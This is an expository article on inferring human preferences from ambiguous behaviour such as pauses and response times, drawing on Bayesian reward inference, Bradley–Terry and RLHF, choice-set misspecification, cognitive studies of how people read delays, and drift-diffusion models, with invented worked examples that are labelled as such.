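# Inferring Human Preferences from Ambiguous Behavioural Signals

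## How preferences are inferred from behaviour, and what makes a signal ambiguous

Preference inference is the task of working out what a person wants from what the person does. Suppose a software assistant proposes a plan for a work trip, with an early train and a cheap hotel, and the person waits five seconds before saying "ok". The "ok" is some evidence that the person wants the plan. The pause is harder to interpret because it might come from reluctance, from careful reading of a plan the person likes, or from a phone buzzing in a pocket. A system that learns from behaviour must either interpret the pause or ignore it.

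Machine-learning researchers usually represent preferences as a reward function, which gives each outcome a number for how much the person wants it. They infer this function from behaviour because it is hard to write down. Milli (2022), in *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals*, gives the example of a self-driving car. It is difficult to state how to weigh distance from other cars against arriving on time, but people can still drive, and the way they drive is evidence of what they prefer. Implicit feedback is behaviour that carries information about preferences, though the person did not produce it to convey any. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, mention shoes lined up at an entrance, from which a household robot could infer that someone cares how they are arranged. Similarly, if someone pauses before saying "ok", the "ok" is an explicit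 answer, but the pause is implicit feedback unless the person staged it.

### Bayes' rule and the log-likelihood ratio

The standard tool is Bayes' rule. The learner starts with a prior P(r), which gives each candidate reward function r a probability before any evidence comes in. It also needs an observation model P(b | r), an assumption about how probable each behaviour b is if the person's reward function is r. After behaviour b,

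P(r | b) ∝ P(b | r) × P(r).

Ramachandran and Amir's *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* combines prior knowledge with an expert's actions to produce a probability distribution over reward functions, which represents the learner's uncertainty.

Cut the candidates down to two: the person wants the plan, or does not. Suppose that people who want a plan say "ok" 90% of the time, and that people who do not want it still say "ok" 30% of the time, out of politeness or haste. (These numbers are invented, as are those in the other worked examples here.) The "ok" is then three times as probable if the person wants the plan. The logarithm of that ratio, log(0.9/0.3) = 1.10, is the log-likelihood ratio. A positive value favours "wants it", a negative value favours "does not", and zero means that the observation is worthless for telling the two apart. Logarithms are convenient because evidence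 then adds up:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + log-likelihood ratio.

From even odds, the "ok" takes the learner to 3 to 1, or 75%.

Suppose that, among people who go on to say "ok", 20% of those who want the plan pause for five seconds first, compared with 40% of those who don't. The pause then contributes log(0.2/0.4) = −0.69, which lowers the total to 0.41 and the probability that the person wants the plan from 75% to 60%. If the two percentages were reversed, perhaps because people check the details only of plans they mean to use, the pause would contribute +0.69 and raise the probability to 86%. If both were 30%, the pause would have no effect and the probability would stay at 75%.

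All three calculations used the same behaviour but different observation models. The observation model, which the learner brings to the data, determines the sign of a signal, meaning whether it counts for or against an option.

### The noisily rational choice rule

Nobody has a table of probabilities for every behaviour under every reward function, so researchers mostly derive the observation model from one assumption: people tend to choose what is better by their own lights, and do so more dependably when the difference is large. In symbols,

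P(choice c | r) = exp(β × r(c)) / Σ exp(β × r(c′)),

where the sum runs over all the options c′ that the person had. This is the noisily rational, or Boltzmann-rational, choice rule. The rationality parameter β sets how closely choice follows reward. Take two options, one better than the other by 1. At β = 0 the person picks at random. At β = 1 the person picks the better option 73% of the time, at β = 3 about 95%, and as β grows without limit, always. A negative β describes someone who tends to pick the worse option: at β = −1, the better one wins only 27% of the time.

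Jeon and colleagues derive the rule above by assuming only that a person falls short of the best available reward by some average amount ε, then taking the highest-entropy distribution that fits. β shrinks as ε grows. The rule is therefore the least committal description of someone who does fairly well on average. The derivation does not show that people's mistakes are in fact scattered this way, and many human mistakes are systematic.

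With two options A and B the rule simplifies to

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (r(A) − r(B)))).

When β is 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model, the standard model of pairwise choice. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the model to Zermelo in 1929 and its formalisation to Bradley and Terry in 1952. The choice probabilities depend only on the difference in reward, so adding 10 to every reward changes none of them. Absolute levels of reward are therefore not identifiable, even with unlimited data of this kind. A learner also cannot separate β from the scale of the rewards, because doubling one and halving the other leaves every prediction unchanged.

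Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training language models to do what people want, fits a reward model to annotators' picks between pairs of responses, choosing the rewards that make those picks most probable. Developers then train the language model to produce responses with high predicted reward, with a penalty for straying far from its earlier behaviour, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

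The choice rule has known faults. Fang and colleagues note that Bradley–Terry imposes a consistent ranking, so no set of rewards can reproduce preferences that run in a circle, as in rock, paper, scissors. Choices among more than two options also raise the red bus–blue bus problem. Suppose a commuter is indifferent between driving and taking a red bus, and picks each half the time. If a blue bus is added that differs only in colour, the rule predicts that the commuter will drive only a third of the time. So it matters which options the learner lists and how finely it divides them.

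When a person chooses A from two options, A and B, the log-likelihood ratio of the hypothesis that A is better by d to the hypothesis that B is better by d is β × d. The choice is stronger evidence when β is larger in magnitude, and it favours the hypothesis that B is better when β is negative.

### Behaviour as an implicit choice

Most behaviour, unlike a comparison, does not come with an explicit set of options. Jeon and colleagues propose treating it as a choice anyway, an approach they call reward-rational implicit choice. The learner first specifies the set of options that the person was choosing from, perhaps without noticing. It then specifies a grounding, which maps each option to the outcome it leads to. The grounding is needed because reward functions score outcomes, and an option such as a shove or a sentence is not itself an outcome. Finally, the learner applies the choice rule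 to the rewards of those outcomes.

When a robot arm carries a cup over a laptop, a person may correct it by pushing the arm aside. The options are all the pushes the person could have given, harder or softer and in any direction. The grounding turns each push into a path by smoothly bending the planned path through the point the arm was pushed to, keeping the start and end fixed. The learner then treats the path from the actual push as probably better than the paths from the other pushes. It learns something about how far to stay from laptops, as well as that the first path was wrong.

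Switching a robot off works the same way, though it seems to carry much less information. The person can press the switch, which leads to the path so far followed by standing still, or do nothing, which leads to the path the robot was about to complete. With β set to 1 and a reward of 0 for standing still, the rule gives a 98% chance that the person presses the switch if carrying on would break something (a reward of −4), and a 27% chance if carrying on would be mildly useful (+1). A press therefore has a log-likelihood ratio of about 1.3 in favour of breakage.

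With the same numbers, the ratio for a person who does nothing is −3.7, so under this model inaction is much stronger evidence than action. It is strong evidence only if we assume the person was watching and could reach the switch, since someone in the next room would also do nothing.

Praise and punishment can also have a surprising grounding. Jeon and colleagues point to experiments in which people rewarded a learner for doing better than they expected, whereas a literal reading would treat the reward as a score. On the first reading, "good" after a clumsy attempt means only that the person expected worse.

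### What were the alternatives to waiting?

An outsider can make a decent guess at what else the person might have done in the cases of the push and the switch. The pause is much less clear, because three sets of options are all plausible. The two hypotheses in the table are that the plan is better than the alternative by d, or worse by d.

| What the person was choosing between | What waiting amounts to | Log-likelihood ratio of the pause |
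|---|---|---|
| Interrupting the assistant, or letting the proposal stand | Letting it stand | +β × d, for the plan |
| Accepting at once, or looking for something better | Looking for something better | −β × d, against the plan |
| "Ok", "no" or a change; waiting was never an option | The time it takes to read or decide | None, because the rule does not cover it |

Every row uses the same choice rule and the same β, but the sign flips between the top two rows. In the bottom row, the rule can't explain the five-second delay, because the person chose the answer but not how long it took.

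Two of these readings appear, in similar form, in a single paper. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024), which builds a classification of feedback from 141 papers, notes that when people are free to comment or not, a lack of engagement can be taken for silent agreement, which is close to the top row. It also classes thinking time as "meta-level" feedback, which tells a learner about the person's state of knowledge and does not translate directly into reward. This is close to the bottom row. Both readings seem reasonable, and a designer who knows only that the person took five seconds cannot tell which is right.

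Jeon and colleagues warn that an implicit set of options is risky because nobody observes it, and they expect that some feedback will not fit the formalism. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied what happens when the learner gets the set wrong. In their opening example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because they noticed only its flashy wrapping. A robot that assumes the shopper also saw a cheaper, bigger packet will conclude that the shopper likes flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

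They then ran simulations on small grids in which a person demonstrated a route past patches of lava. A robot inferred the person's rewards from the route, but had a wrong idea of which routes had been available. They measured regret, the true reward lost by acting on the mistaken inference instead of the correct one. Median regret was zero for every kind of error they tried, so a wrong set of options often did no harm. The harm was concentrated in one class of error, where the best route was one the robot wrongly thought was available and the robot had also left out some of the person's real options. Mean regret there was 2.06, against 0.23 when the robot's set included everything the person could do, and the worst case reached 24.7. In the worst cases, the route the person chose was the poorest on the robot's list. One robot inferred that a person who wanted a short route with little lava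 wanted a long route with a lot of it.

The people were simulated on toy grids, with sets of options drawn mostly at random, so the numbers do not measure how often this happens in practice. They do show that an error about the alternatives can reverse what the learner infers. Interpreting a pause using the wrong row of the table is an error of this type.

### Noisy signals and ambiguous signals

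A learner may lack four different pieces of information here. Treating all of this as "noise" and giving the pause a low weight fails to distinguish between them.

Signals differ in how reliable they are. Suppose the assistant had a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down button, and the person sometimes hit the wrong one. The learner knows what each button means but not whether a particular press was a slip. Reliability, written q, is the probability that a signal, read in the assumed way, agrees with the person's preference. A signal is noisy if its sign is known but it is sometimes wrong, and independent errors average out over repeated signals. With q = 0.6, each press shifts the log-odds by only log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. But if the person reacts to the same plan 100 times and the slips are independent, about 60 presses will be right and 40 wrong, and the surplus of 20 gives odds of more than 3,000 to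 1 in favour of the person's actual preference.

A different problem arises when the learner doesn't know a signal's sign, meaning whether it counts for or against a plan. If the learner still assumes a q of 0.6 but counts pauses against a plan, when this person's pauses in fact go with plans they like, only 40 readings in 100 will point the right way. The learner will reach the same odds of 3,000 to 1, but for the wrong conclusion, and another hundred observations will raise those odds further.

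A signal can also be ambiguous about which part of the situation it concerns. The person may have paused over the early train and had no objection to the hotel. Metz and colleagues use the term partial coverage for cases where someone rates a whole episode while reacting to one salient part of it. A learner that attributes the pause to the entire plan will wrongly count it against cheap hotels. Seeing the same plan again does not help, but seeing the train paired with other hotels might, provided the learner has already judged correctly whether the pause counts for or against the plan.

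A pause after a proposed plan may have nothing to do with preferences, because the person may read slowly or the doorbell may have rung. The correct log-likelihood ratio is then zero, and giving the pause even a small weight causes errors that accumulate if the cause recurs. After enough proposals, a learner that counts every pause slightly against the plan will wrongly infer that a slow reader dislikes all of them.

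A signal is noisy when its reliability is in doubt, and ambiguous when its sign, or whether it is connected to the preference at all, is unknown or changes with the situation. The "ok" in the example is noisy, since people sometimes agree to things they do not want, but hardly anyone would read it as a refusal. The pause is ambiguous, at least for an assistant meeting this person for the first time. An assistant that had seen the same person answer hundreds of proposals, and which trips they later cancelled, might know what a five-second pause usually means from them, in which case the pause could be merely noisy.

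## Why people pause and how others read it

Whether a pause counts for or against a plan depends on its cause, which is seldom clear from the pause itself. Yet people guess at the causes of one another's pauses all the time. Berke, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2023), in *Thinking about Thinking as Rational Computation*, imagine meeting an old friend in the street and asking what she is doing downtown. The question is easy, so if she pauses before answering, she may not want to tell, or she may be wondering why she was asked. If she was rushing along, she may be collecting her thoughts. If the silence goes on, she may not have heard.

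### Causes of a pause

The table lists common causes, using the assistant that proposed a work trip with an early train and a cheap hotel.

| Cause | What the person is doing | What it implies about the preference |
|---|---|---|
| A close comparison | Weighing the early train against a later one that looks about as good | The preference is weak, whichever way the answer goes |
| Reluctance to refuse | Looking for a polite way to say no | The person does not want the plan |
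| Working out a hard problem | Checking whether the connections fit around a meeting | Little, or slightly in favour if people check only plans they might accept |
| Recall | Trying to remember whether this was the noisy hotel | Nothing until the memory comes back |
| Distraction | Answering the door | Nothing |
| Yielding to someone | Letting a colleague on the same trip answer first | Nothing about the plan itself |

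Only a pause caused by reluctance clearly shows which option the person favours, while one caused by a close comparison shows how much they care.

Listeners narrow down the possible reasons for a pause by considering what kind of question came before it. *Thinking takes time* (Richardson and Keil, 2022) reviews earlier studies in which adults heard similarly long delays as reluctance after a request, a failing memory after a trivia question, and indecision after a choice between desirable things. A pause after a proposed trip is harder to classify because the person is being asked to consent, has something to check, and may compare the trip with others, so all three readings remain possible.

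### Bayesian inverse reasoning

Berke and Jara-Ettinger proposed a formal account of such guesses in *Thinking about thinking through inverse reasoning* (2021), where participants judged why an agent paused on its way through a maze. In this account, which they call Bayesian inverse reasoning, the observer has a model of how long a sensible person would need to think and uses Bayes' rule to infer why the agent paused. The model assumes rational mental effort, meaning that people prefer to avoid mental effort and think only as much as their goals require.

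The 2023 version uses Rush Hour, a puzzle in which cars sit on a six-by-six grid and slide only forwards or backwards. The player has to get a red car to the exit. The model starts from that goal and, if other cars block the way, adds a sub-goal for moving each of them, which may mean moving further cars first. When it has to choose which car to deal with, or where to put it, it estimates the effort involved and usually takes the cheapest option. Two rules define the effort:

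cost of clearing a blockage = cost of the cheapest move that clears it

cost of a move = 1 + cost of clearing whatever blocks that move + a penalty if the car would end up in the way of a later move

Sliding a car into an empty square therefore takes 1 move. If another car occupies that square and can slide away freely, it takes 2.

The model makes some choices at random, and it restarts if it goes in a circle or its plan gets too deep. Repeated runs on the same puzzle therefore take different numbers of steps, which gives a probability distribution over how much thinking the puzzle needs. Berke and colleagues converted steps to seconds by assuming an average of 1.8 seconds per step, a rough figure based on five people who each solved four puzzles in their heads.

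The final ingredient is whatever else could change the length of the pause. For daydreaming, the model assumes that a daydream happens half the time and lasts anything up to 60 seconds:

pause = seconds per step × number of steps + length of any daydream.

For memory, it assumes that the person remembers the rest of the solution at a random step and stops thinking early. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each combination of thinking and daydreaming, or of thinking and remembering, that could have produced the pause.

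Suppose one puzzle takes about 3 steps and another about 15. At 1.8 seconds a step, the easy one needs roughly 5 seconds of thought and the hard one 27. A 30-second pause leaves 25 seconds unexplained for the easy puzzle but only 3 for the hard one. The observer should suspect daydreaming in the first case and hard thinking in the second.

To test whether people reason this way, Berke and colleagues showed 120 Americans videos in which a puzzle stayed still for a while before the words "Got it!" and the solution appeared. They explained that a character called Alex was solving each puzzle mentally and sometimes daydreamed. Each of the 12 puzzles appeared with three different pauses, which ranged from 2.5 to 50 seconds across the set. Participants used a slider to estimate how much of the pause Alex had spent daydreaming. A second group of 120 saw the same puzzles with pauses of 1 to 10 seconds,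 learned that Alex had solved them all before, and estimated how much of each solution Alex had remembered.

The researchers averaged the judgements for each video and compared them with the predictions of their model and two rival models. One rival also estimated the thinking required, but searched through moves in order without favouring promising ones. The other used only the number of moves in the solution.

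| Model | Correlation with judgements of daydreaming | Correlation with judgements of remembering |
|---|---|---|
| Rational mental effort | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Unselective search | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Number of moves only | 0.67 | 0.23 |

An observer can see only the number of moves in the solution, and that number was a poor predictor of judgements of remembering. People evidently estimated the hidden thinking too. The evidence that they expect this thinking to be efficient is weaker, because predictions that assumed unselective search were also fairly accurate.

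These correlations measure how closely the model matches average human opinion, not how accurate it is. Alex was fictional and the researchers chose the pauses, so there was no true amount of daydreaming to compare the answers with. Participants also had help that people lack when they meet an unexplained silence, because the researchers told them which explanations to consider and showed them two warm-up videos to convey how fast Alex normally thought.

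A later preprint, *People Reconstruct Others' Cognitive Processes by Representing Their Minds as Computational Systems*, extends the method over six experiments. In the first four, participants inferred what someone was thinking about, how fast that person reasoned, whether they had recalled an answer and whether they had been distracted. The model captured these graded judgements quantitatively. The fifth experiment indicated that people estimate how hard a problem is by thinking about it themselves. The sixth indicated that they can do this without assuming that others think exactly as they do.

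That last result is surprising, because quick thinkers might be expected to find everyone else slow. *No signatures of first-person biases in Theory of Mind judgments about thinking* (Berke, Sterling and colleagues, 2024) tested for this bias in 300 people, who judged Alex's daydreaming and then solved other, timed puzzles. All but six reported trying to solve Alex's puzzles in their heads. If they had assumed that Alex thought as fast as they did, faster solvers would have judged that Alex daydreamed more. Among the 202 people in the simplest analysis, the correlation between solving time and judged daydreaming was 0.02 (95% confidence interval −0.12 to 0.16). A strong bias is therefore unlikely, though the study could have missed a small one.

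To interpret pauses this way, an assistant would need its own estimate of how long a plan takes to check. It could base that estimate on, for example, how long people usually spend on plans of similar length.

### How children read delays and disfluencies

Children understand from an early age that thinking takes time. Richardson and Keil showed 90 children aged 5 to 10, and 45 adults, characters who looked at a difficult route-finding puzzle and signalled after about 3 or 20 seconds that they had the answer. Participants rated each character from 1 ("definitely remembering" the answer) to 4 ("definitely figuring it out for the first time"). Adults gave the fast characters an average of 1.47 and the slow ones 3.45. Children aged 8 to 10 gave 1.80 and 3.21. The difference was in the same direction but smaller among children aged 5 to 7, who gave 2.13 and 2.75.

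Fast answers did not always impress people. When the characters were all new to the puzzle, a separate group of adults thought the fast answers were probably wrong, rating their correctness 1.77 on a four-point scale, compared with 2.76 for the slow ones. Similarly, a quick "ok" to a complicated trip plan can make others suspect that the person hasn't read it.

In a third experiment, 96 children aged 6 to 8 and 32 adults could not see which of two puzzles a character had drawn. They used the character's response time to guess which it was, on a scale from 1 (the easy puzzle) to 4 (the hard one). Adults were nearly certain in both cases, averaging 1.12 after a 3-second response and 3.88 after a 20-second one. The children also took a fast answer as a sign of the easy puzzle, with averages between 1.55 and 1.97 depending on age. After a slow answer, their averages were between 2.41 and 2.58,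 close to the midpoint of 2.5. They thought slow characters were more likely than fast ones to have the hard puzzle, but were undecided about which puzzle a slow character had, perhaps because a person can be slow for more reasons than they can be fast. Richardson and Keil note that distraction and conscientiousness can both lengthen a response.

Much younger children make use of disfluencies such as "uh" and "um". In studies that Richardson and Keil review, 30-month-olds who heard a speaker hesitate looked towards an unfamiliar or hard-to-describe object before the speaker named anything. They seemed to treat the "uh" as a sign that the speaker was struggling to find a word. If the speaker often forgot the names of ordinary things, children no longer linked the hesitation to the unfamiliar object, because forgetfulness was enough to explain it.

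### What people infer about preferences

Alex and the characters in the children's experiments always wanted to solve the puzzle. *A rational model of people's inferences about others' preferences* (Gates, Callaway and colleagues, 2021) instead studies delays before choices, where the observer wants to know what the other person likes. Its model assumes that the observer expects people to take longer when they like the options about equally, as the drift-diffusion model predicts, and applies Bayes' rule to infer the preference from the choice and its timing.

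One study analysed ratings from 415 people who watched videos of a person choosing between two covered items, A and B, after 3, 5, 7 or 9 seconds. They rated how strongly the person preferred the chosen item, on a scale that effectively ran from 0 (neutral) to 50 (strong). Each extra second lowered the fitted rating by 2.87 points, from about 36 after three seconds to about 19 after nine. Forty of the participants gave the maximum rating every time, however long the person took to choose.

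A second experiment tested whether people could use delays to predict a choice they had not seen. If someone takes A over B in three seconds, then A over C in nine, the choices show that A is best but not how B compares with C. The delays suggest that C was closer to A in appeal, so the person should prefer C to B. The 478 participants leaned towards C by 8 points on a scale that ran 50 points in either direction. When the person had taken B over A quickly and C over A slowly, participants leaned towards B by 14.5 points. They leaned by 22 to 25 points when the choices alone were enough to predict the unseen one.

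The slow decision raised participants' estimates of C when the person had rejected C and lowered them when the person had picked it. In both cases, the estimate for C moved closer to the estimate for A. The direction of the effect depended on the choice that followed the delay, so a learner that always counted delay in C's favour, or always against it, would get one of the two cases wrong.

Gates and colleagues also asked whether it matters who is pausing. A careless person may decide quickly without caring much about either item, whereas a quick decision from a careful person suggests a strong preference. In three experiments with about 480 people each, participants inferred stronger preferences when the chooser was careful. The model also predicted that a delay should affect the inference more when the chooser is careful, but the evidence for this was weak. The effect fell just short of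 statistical significance in the first experiment, reached it in the second (p = 0.038), and was absent in the third. In the second experiment, 71% of participants would have failed the attention check planned for the first, because they made too many mistakes about whether the chooser was careful or careless.

Nothing in these experiments was hard to work out, and the person in the videos had nobody to offend. Participants therefore had little reason to attribute a delay to anything except a close choice or, in the later experiments, a careful temperament. The results show how people interpret a delay when most of the causes in the table do not apply.

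In *Humans can infer social preferences from decision speed alone* (Bavard, Stuchlý and colleagues, 2024), participants played a game that involved social decisions and then tried to work out other players' preferences. They often succeeded even when they could see only how long each decision took, without seeing the choices. The observers did know which options the other person was considering, an important condition noted in a press release carried by Scimex, *We can guess the choices of others*.

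Suppose someone repeatedly chooses between keeping £10 and keeping £8 while letting a stranger have an amount that varies. An observer sees how long each decision takes but not what the person chooses. The person decides quickly when the stranger would get £1, slowly at £3 and quickly again at £9, so the observer can infer that the person finds the two options about equal at £3. If the person likes strangers to have more money, the observer can also predict that they keep the £10 at £1 and share at £9. This prediction requires several decisions, known options and that assumption about what the person likes. It would fail for someone who resents strangers' gains, because more money for the stranger would make sharing less attractive. The observer could not even identify the point of indifference from a single pause before an unseen answer.

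### Fixed meanings in robotics

Robot designers usually decide in advance what a hesitation means. When a person and a robot arm reach for the same part, stopping short or drawing back can settle who goes first. This kind of hesitation belongs in the last row of the table, yielding to someone, and it would be a mistake to read it as doubt about whether the part is worth having.

An assembly system from 2026 uses a similarly narrow definition for people, counting low hand movement as hesitation only while a joint task is unfinished. This excludes workers whose hands are still because the job is over. The definition alone doesn't distinguish a worker who is stuck from one who is reading the instructions or waiting for the robot. That difference may not matter much for a robot that only has to decide whether to slow down.

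It is reasonable to give a pause a fixed meaning when the task has ruled out most other causes, but a learner inferring whether someone likes a plan cannot rely on the task to do this.

### The same pause after a simple plan and a complex one

Suppose that the travel assistant starts with a 0.3 probability that the person dislikes the plan, and that it has not yet heard an answer. The plan is simple, with one train and one hotel. A long pause has a probability of 0.6 if the person dislikes the plan and 0.2 if they like it. After a long pause,

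P(dislike | pause) = (0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.18 / 0.32 = 0.56.

Now suppose that the plan is complex, with four cities and several connections. Almost everyone pauses: the probability is 0.80 for people who dislike the plan and 0.85 for people who like it. Then

P(dislike | pause) = (0.3 × 0.80) / (0.3 × 0.80 + 0.7 × 0.85) = 0.24 / 0.835 = 0.29.

For the simple plan, the pause has a log-likelihood ratio of −1.10 for liking, so it is fairly strong evidence that the person doesn't like the plan. For the complex plan, the ratio is +0.06, so the pause is almost no evidence either way.

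The causes in the table can produce these numbers. Suppose distraction causes a long pause 20% of the time, whatever the person thinks of the plan. For the simple plan, suppose the only other cause is reluctance to refuse, which makes half of the undistracted people who dislike the plan pause. The probability of a long pause is then 0.2 for people who like the plan and 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6 for people who dislike it. For the complex plan, suppose about 81% of undistracted people who like it pause to check the details. People who dislike it may spot a fatal flaw early and stop reading, so suppose only 75% of the undistracted ones pause, either to check the details or because they are reluctant to refuse. The probabilities are then 0.85 for people who like the plan and 0.80 for people who dislike it.

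The assistant has to average over the possible causes of a pause, not just act on the most likely one. After a pause over the simple plan, the probability that distraction caused it is 0.2 / 0.32, or 62.5%. An assistant that treated distraction as certain would ignore the pause and leave the probability of dislike at 0.3. But there is also a 37.5% probability that the person was reluctant to refuse, in which case they certainly dislike the plan. Weighting both causes gives a probability of dislike of 0.625 × 0.3 + 0.375 × 1 = 0.56, as before.

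The assistant also has to take into account which kind of plan it proposed. Suppose half of its plans are simple and half complex, but its observation model treats them alike. It would then use the average probabilities of a long pause, 0.70 for people who dislike a plan and 0.525 for people who like it, and every long pause would raise the probability of dislike from 0.30 to 0.36. That is too low for the simple plans and too high for the complex ones. Collecting more pauses would make the assistant's estimates of the two averages more precise, but it wouldn't correct either error.

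## Response time as evidence of how strong a preference is

A close comparison is one cause that can lengthen a pause, and it has a well-developed mathematical theory. Psychologists often explain why close choices are slow with the drift-diffusion model, in which noisy evidence accumulates until it reaches one of two boundaries. The boundary it reaches determines the choice, and when it gets there determines the response time, the time between the presentation of a choice and the person's answer.

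In this model, a response time provides a good deal of information about preference strength, meaning how large the difference in value is between two options, but much less about which option the person prefers.

### The drift-diffusion model

Suppose the travel assistant asks the person to choose between an early train, A, and a late one, B. In the model, the person's evidence starts at zero and changes over time t as

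evidence = v × t + noise.

The drift v is the value of A minus the value of B, so it is positive if the person prefers A. The noise is Brownian motion, a continuous random walk whose variance grows by 1 per unit of time. The person chooses A when the evidence reaches +b and B when it reaches −b. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* that b represents caution. Someone with a higher b needs more evidence, so they answer more slowly and more consistently. Times are in the model's own units, not seconds.

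The choice probability follows from a property of Brownian motion with drift: the average of exp(−2v × evidence) stays at its starting value of 1. When the person answers, this quantity is exp(−2bv) if they chose A and exp(2bv) if they chose B. If p is the probability of choosing A, then

p × exp(−2bv) + (1 − p) × exp(2bv) = 1,

and solving for p gives

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−2bv)) = σ(2bv),

where σ is the logistic function. This is the Bradley–Terry rule with 2b in place of β, so a learner that ignores the times is back to the standard model of pairwise choice.

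The mean time takes one more step. Evidence grows by v per unit of time on average, so the average evidence at the moment of answering equals v times the mean response time. That average is also b × p − b × (1 − p), which simplifies to b × tanh(bv). Therefore

mean response time = (b / v) × tanh(bv),

or b² when v is zero. With b = 1, the two formulas give these values:

| Drift v | Probability of choosing A | Mean response time |
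|---|---|---|
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.48 |
| 0.2 | 60% | 0.99 |
| −0.2 | 40% | 0.99 |
| −2 | 2% | 0.48 |

Response times are most useful for telling strong preferences apart, and choices help more with weak ones. If v doubles from 2 to 4, the mean time halves, but the probability of choosing A rises by less than two percentage points, and a learner might need a hundred or more choices to notice. If v doubles from 0.2 to 0.4, the probability rises from 60% to 69%, while the mean time falls only from 0.99 to 0.95.

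A single response time is a poor guide to how strong a preference is. In a drift-diffusion model, the drift rate v represents the strength of the preference, and the threshold b is the amount of evidence needed to make a choice. With b = 1, the standard deviation of response times is about 0.8 when v is 0.2 and 0.3 when v is 2, so the two distributions overlap heavily.

If a learner compares response times across people without looking at how consistent each person's choices are, it will also mistake cautious people for indifferent ones. A cautious person with b = 2 and a strong preference of v = 2 has a mean response time of 1.0, almost exactly the same as a less cautious person with b = 1 and v = 0.2. But the cautious person picks A 99.97% of the time, and the other only 60%.

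### The answer supplies the sign

Response times have the same distribution for v = 2 and v = −2, so the table shows the same mean for both. A learner that sees only how long the person took can estimate the size of v but not its sign.

If the learner has seen the person's choice and already knows how strong the preference is, the response time adds nothing about the preference's direction. In the model, the probability density of choosing A at time t is exp(bv − v²t/2) times a factor that does not depend on the drift v. When the density for a drift of +d is divided by the density for −d, the terms with t cancel, so the log-likelihood ratio is 2bd however long the person took.

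The learner usually does not know how strong the preference is, so the response time affects how much evidence the answer provides. Suppose b = 1, the strength is equally likely to be 2 or 0.2, and the person is equally likely to prefer either train. If the person answers "A" and the learner ignores the response time, the probability that the person prefers A is 79%. If the answer came at 0.3, the strong preference is more likely and the probability is 86%. If it came at 2, the weak preference is much more likely and the probability is 62%. Under this model, a slower answer would bring the probability closer to 60% but never below 50%, so A would remain the more likely preference.

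The participants in Gates and colleagues' experiments read delays in the same way.

### What a starting bias changes

Everything so far assumes that evidence starts halfway between the boundaries. Someone who usually goes along with the assistant's proposals may start closer to "accept" than to "refuse". Call the starting point z, let +b stand for accepting the plan, and let v be positive if the person likes it. The same derivation gives

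P(accept) = (1 − exp(−2v(b + z))) / (1 − exp(−4bv)).

With b = 1 and z = 0.5, a person who likes the plan (v = 1) accepts 97% of the time and takes 0.44 on average. A person who dislikes it just as much (v = −1) accepts 36% of the time and takes 0.79 on average. Without the bias, both would take 0.76 on average.

When a person is inclined to accept, a long pause before any answer is evidence against the plan, because they would probably have accepted already if they liked it. The log-likelihood ratio approaches −2vz, which is −1 here, as the pause lengthens. For someone inclined to refuse, with z = −0.5, the same pause is evidence for the plan, and the ratio approaches +1. An assistant that knows which way a person leans could use the pause as evidence before they answer, but if it guesses the lean wrongly, it will count the pause in the wrong direction.

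Once the person answers, the response time again cancels out of the likelihood ratio for any fixed preference strength. In the example with z = 0.5, the log-likelihood ratio is +1 for an acceptance and −3 for a refusal, however long the person took. The refusal is stronger evidence because the person was initially inclined to accept.

Ignoring bias is more dangerous when judging how strong a preference is. A person who is indifferent to the plans they are offered, with v = 0 and z = 0.5, accepts 75% of them. Their acceptances take 0.58 on average and their refusals 1.25. A learner that assumes no bias would wrongly conclude that this person strongly likes the plans they accept and only mildly dislikes those they refuse.

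Some researchers have made the related mistake of inferring that selfish or generous choices are intuitive because they are faster on average. In *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference*, Krajbich, Bartling, Hare and Fehr (2015) objected that this ignores how strongly people preferred one option to the other. If the offers in an experiment make the selfish option much more attractive to most people, selfish choices will be fast even if selfishness isn't intuitive. They showed that they could reproduce, remove or reverse the reported link between speed and selfishness by changing the offers. When they controlled for preference strength in two datasets, they found no evidence that either type of choice was systematically faster.

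Their objection applies to averages that leave out preference strength. It does not rule out finding a bias by comparing choices of equal strength, as in the 0.44 and 0.79 above. This comparison is harder for a preference learner, because it has to infer strength. If the person answers the same question many times, the learner can compare how long acceptances and refusals take. In the unbiased model with a fixed drift, they take equally long on average. A lasting difference suggests a starting bias, or a preference that changes from one occasion to the next.

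### Finding the point of indifference

A learner that controls the questions can do more with times. Suppose the late train costs extra, and the assistant varies the surcharge. The person values the late train at £20 more than the early one, and the drift towards it is 0.1 for each pound of difference. With b = 1, the mean response times are:

| Surcharge | Drift towards the late train | Mean response time |
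|---|---|---|
| £5 | 1.5 | 0.60 |
| £15 | 0.5 | 0.92 |
| £20 | 0 | 1.00 |
| £25 | −0.5 | 0.92 |
| £40 | −2 | 0.48 |

As in the earlier example of sharing money with a stranger, the slowest answers show where the person is indifferent, which here is at £20. To predict the choices on either side of £20, the assistant again has to assume which direction the person prefers, in this case paying less.

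Konovalov and Krajbich (2019), in *Revealed strength of preference*, used data from several choice experiments to test whether real response times are informative enough to infer strength of preference. Even when everyone had chosen the same option, the researchers could rank people by response time and predict their behaviour on other questions. Response times also helped to predict whether someone would reverse a decision when asked the same question again. As a proof of concept, the researchers recovered individual preference parameters from response times alone.

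The method needs many answers because the mean times at £15 and £20 differ by only 0.08, while individual times vary by about 0.8 around their mean. Fitting the whole curve works better, because the quick answers at low and high prices help to estimate its middle.

### Preferences without assumptions about noise

The drift-diffusion model makes specific assumptions about noise. In *Time Will Tell*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021) asked what response times can reveal if the learner does not know how the noise is distributed.

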